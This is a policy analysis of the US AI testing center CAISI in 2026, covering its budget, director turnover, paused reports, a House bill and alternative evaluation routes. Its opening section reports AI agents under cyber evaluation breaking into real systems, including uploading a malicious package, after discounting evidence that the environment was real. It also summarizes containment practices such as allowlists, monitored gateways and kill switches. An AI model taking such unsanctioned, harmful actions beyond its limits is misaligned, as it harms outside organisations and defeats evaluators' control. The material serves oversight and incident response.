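In 2026, several tests of hacking ability affected people outside the tests. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and the institute changed its test procedures afterwards. UK AISI is a government body with years of experience, so CAISI can't assume it would avoid the same mistake.

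Anthropic disclosed four other incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Evaluators had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

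These models mistook the real world for a test, whereas evaluators worry about models recognizing tests. More realistic simulations make a test harder to recognize, but a model that has seen many of them may also be quicker to assume that a real company's server is simulated.

NIST responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which it wrote with the NSA and CISA. The document lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Hale (2026) points out in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Developers give CAISI these kinds of models, so the advice also applies to CAISI's own work.

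The three agencies define a control incident as a case where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The limits can be implicit, and an incident counts even if no outside party is harmed. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email, its actions count as instructed, so this is a different kind of incident. A separate category covers near-misses, such as when an agent finds an open internet connection but doesn't use it. Recording near-misses gives an organization a chance to fix a fault before it causes damage.

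Several practices would have helped in Anthropic's cases. Evaluators should let agents connect only to approved addresses, route that traffic through a monitored gateway, and build a way to stop the agents quickly. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit errors in the set-up. This last point is probably the most important, because it means that telling agents to stay inside the simulation is not enough. If each of 200 test runs independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

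Under the practices, organizations should also run drills, work with outside auditors, and check that containment works before restarting an agent. After an incident, they should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. NIST plans further work on how to share incident information and how responsibilities are divided among developers, the organizations that deploy their models, and users.

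Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks evaluators to set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident, but a company can use it only if it knows that an AI agent broke into its systems and whose agent it was. The company has no agreement with the developer or with CAISI, and no voluntary practice obliges either of them to tell it about the break-in.

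## Money, staff and independence in 2026

When CAISI helped write the October advice on agents that escape their limits, it had no permanent director and a budget of at most $10 million for the year. White House officials had also begun to take over some of its management. These conditions affect how many tests CAISI can run and whether anyone outside the government sees the results, but they don't make the tests less accurate.

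### What $10 million buys

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, at about eight times that amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, gives CAISI about $15 million and UK AISI almost six times as much. Its CAISI figure is higher because it includes a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

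UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff. With almost six times the money, it can spend up to twice as much per employee, which leaves more for computing and outside experts. CAISI seems to be short of staff rather than skill. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

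The developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the gap in resources between UK AISI and the much smaller CAISI matters, but the evidence is weak because the companies may have left out problems that CAISI reported.

Whether $10 million is enough depends on the kind of test. CAISI allows a model up to 500,000 weighted tokens for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 250 million for the whole benchmark. At a guessed price of $25 per million tokens for a leading model, one run would cost at most about $6,000, and five runs about $31,000. Testing 20 models a year on ten benchmarks of that size, with five runs of each, could cost more than $6 million. CAISI's bill is probably much lower, because most benchmarks need far fewer tokens and a developer might waive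 the charge.

Staff are likely to be the larger expense. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, 40 employees would use the whole $10 million budget. New questions are expensive too. If CAISI wanted another 600 chemistry questions like those in DualChem, and each took ten hours of expert time at $100 an hour, the set would cost $600,000, or 6% of the budget. CAISI would need similar sets in biology and cybersecurity. By these rough figures, CAISI can afford to run existing benchmarks on most important models but can pay for only a few new sets of expert questions or studies with human participants.

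The whole TREC program cost only $1.7 million in 2009, but its participants ran their own systems and paid for their own computing. CAISI has to run the models itself to check what developers report. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and lost the job four days later. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The Associated Press wrote that the director was hired and then fired, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change of plan. A correction to Mitchell's article removed a statement that Burns would leave CAISI.

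Chris Fall replaced Burns, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. On 20 July a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Fall had resigned after about three months in the job. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

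Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary in a letter of 13 August to explain the turnover. Khanna first writes that Fall resigned, but later cites reports that the White House ousted both directors. Several outlets support that account of Burns's departure, but the department gives a different account of Fall's, and a planned interim appointment would also explain Fall's short stay.

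Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became CAISI's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November, nearly 16 weeks later, that the center still had none. Raman is also responsible for the rest of NIST's work, including official time and fingerprint tests. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to recruit people or negotiate with developers, and is probably less able to refuse a request from the White House.

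### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after the president's order on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Five months later, the Associated Press wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST lists several publications between those two reports, and CAISI released another draft afterwards:

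| Date in 2026 | CAISI publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 16 October | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on uplift studies | Guidance |

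The statement that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. CAISI published no model assessments for 11 weeks, from 1 May to 17 July, which fits the report of a pause. It resumed publishing them less than six weeks after the Journal's article.

Later in its article, the Associated Press makes the narrower claim that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. This fits NIST's list better, because two kinds of results are missing from the list.

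In 2025 CAISI counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, the center is to research such content and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which gives officials room to withhold results. In his letter, Khanna cites reports that the latest evaluations left out results on propaganda, and asks whether CAISI will test for it in future. The titles of the assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 mention only cyber capabilities, which is consistent with those reports.

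Results are also missing for unreleased American models. The last public reports on these models date from 2024, so the June 2026 instruction can't have started the gap in reporting, though it may have prolonged it. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

Politicians from both parties objected to the reported pause. In a letter on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The argument about helping businesses applies equally to findings on American models, which far more American businesses use.

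### Who directs the center

Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick only a copy. This may be because Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. A senior Commerce official told the news website The Information in October that Lutnick had done so six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month Burns lost the job.

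Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized The Information's article on 12 October, also reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, the Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement, in which officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

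The two articles may describe the same plan at different stages, or the White House may have settled for an informal arrangement. CAISI's official tasks have long included coordinating its evaluations with Kratsios's office, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, but this does not mean that CAISI answers to that office.

A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The events of June give this argument some support. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government's restrictions took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities. Yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest between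 presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Some people also expect a center closer to the president to get more money, the Associated Press reported, though Congress would still have to appropriate it.

Critics fear that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have already undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this area.

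There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a CAISI result. Altering a result for an open-weight model would also be risky, since other laboratories can repeat the test. Suppressing results is easier, because officials only have to delay the reports they dislike. Suppose CAISI finds serious faults in 30 of 100 models, and officials approve 90% of the reassuring reports but only half of the alarming ones. The public would see 63 reassuring reports and 15 alarming ones. Serious faults would appear in 19% of the published reports, compared with 30% of the models tested, even though every published report is accurate.

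This makes the reported pause in June more worrying than its short length suggests. If the Journal's sources were right, officials outside CAISI could decide when its reports came out. All the reports published since then are about foreign companies' models, which an American administration has little political reason to protect.

Both sides could have much of what they want, because influence and independence depend on different things. CAISI's experts need to be present when officials make decisions to have influence, and they need control over the test method and what they publish to be independent. NIST's face recognition program protects its independence by committing in advance to publish every result. CAISI could likewise promise to publish at least a summary for every model it tests within, say, 60 days of the model's release, and keep dangerous details in a classified annex. The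 White House could still see the results first, but officials would have to break a public rule to suppress a report.

### The House bill

On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all.

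Obernolte called the yearly sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer explains that House rules stop a bill from raising an agency's funding above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Obernolte also conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

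Even $20 million would be only about a quarter of the British budget, and CAISI might not receive all of it, because Congress can appropriate less than it authorizes. The 2020 act authorized $93.7 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, and the next year's appropriation for CAISI was at most $10 million, though the two figures cover different things.

The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI may hire. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap, saying the right number was not yet clear. The cap could matter more than the budget. If CAISI received $100 million but could hire only a few more experts, it would have to spend much of the money on computing and contractors, and its existing experts would have to supervise the extra work.

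Putting CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, and that security might attract staff. The law alone would not stop the White House from removing a director or delaying a report. The bill calls for a study of whether to move CAISI from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But all these departments answer to the president, so a move might give CAISI better equipment without making it more independent.

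The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress may be more interested. At a hearing on 2 December, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies from January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). In November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Eric Burlison, a Republican, objected that a regulation can take two or three years to write, by which time the technology will probably look entirely different. That is a serious problem for a law that prescribes particular tests, but a weaker objection to funding a body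 that can change its tests when models change.

### Other ways to get models tested

If CAISI can't hire enough experts, it could pay for outside work. The 2020 act already allows NIST's director to support research on benchmarks. A grant pays researchers in advance, which suits universities that can't fund the work themselves. A prize pays only for a finished benchmark, but competitors have to cover their own costs, which gives richer ones an advantage. CAISI could reduce that advantage by offering small grants for promising proposals and a larger prize for the best result.

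To protect the test, the prize rules could require entrants to hand over their questions unpublished, and CAISI could hold back half of the prize until independent experts had checked the answers. A prize of $1 million would take a tenth of CAISI's budget, so money would still limit what it could do, even with outsiders writing the tests. The government would also still choose the winners, and someone with access to unreleased models would still have to run the benchmark.

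Universities and nonprofit groups could also run the tests. They could publish critical reports without asking the White House, and their employees would not count towards the cap in the House bill. An administration would still have some leverage over universities because they depend on federal research grants, but it would have more difficulty silencing several evaluators than a single one.

Independence is a problem for these groups too, as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath showed. A developer can also withdraw early access from an evaluator whose reports it dislikes, and that risk may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, told the December hearing that Congress should require developers to give independent evaluators the access they need. A legal right of access would remove much of the developers'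 influence, but it would not pay for the tests or help with classified questions unless the government gave security clearances to the people using them.

A simpler change is to make sure customers may test what they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly licensed a new AI product under a contract forbidding any "test or review", even though the school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that other buyers could do the same if they read the contract carefully.

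Rules from the White House budget office already give federal agencies some protection, because agencies' contracts must not prevent them from testing AI tools used with the public or for important decisions. Agencies must test what the rules call high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it, and monitor it afterwards. An independent reviewer must also look for gaps in the agency's assessment of the system's effects, but this reviewer works inside the agency.

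Buyers can test a product without special permission from its developer, and in the setting where people will use it. A hospital could find out whether a chatbot misleads the hospital's patients, which CAISI's benchmarks can't measure. But buyers usually see the product only after release, with its filters on, so their tests are a poor way to find dangerous abilities before the public gets a model.

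It also spreads the cost without reducing the total. Federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, and more than 10% of them could affect people's rights or safety. If properly evaluating each of those cost $50,000, again a guess, the government would need at least $8.5 million, nearly as much as CAISI's whole appropriation. Ho and colleagues identify resources and independence as the main institutional problems for evaluation in general. Agencies could save some money by sharing results when they buy the same product for similar work.

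Federal contracts could also give CAISI more access. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes that companies get these contracts only after completing an evaluation based on NIST's methods and "receiving a greenlight for release". This would give developers a commercial reason to submit their models, like the one encryption vendors already have, and it might not require a new law. But if the official who gave the green light answered to the White House, an administration could withhold approval from a company it disliked, whatever the tests had found.
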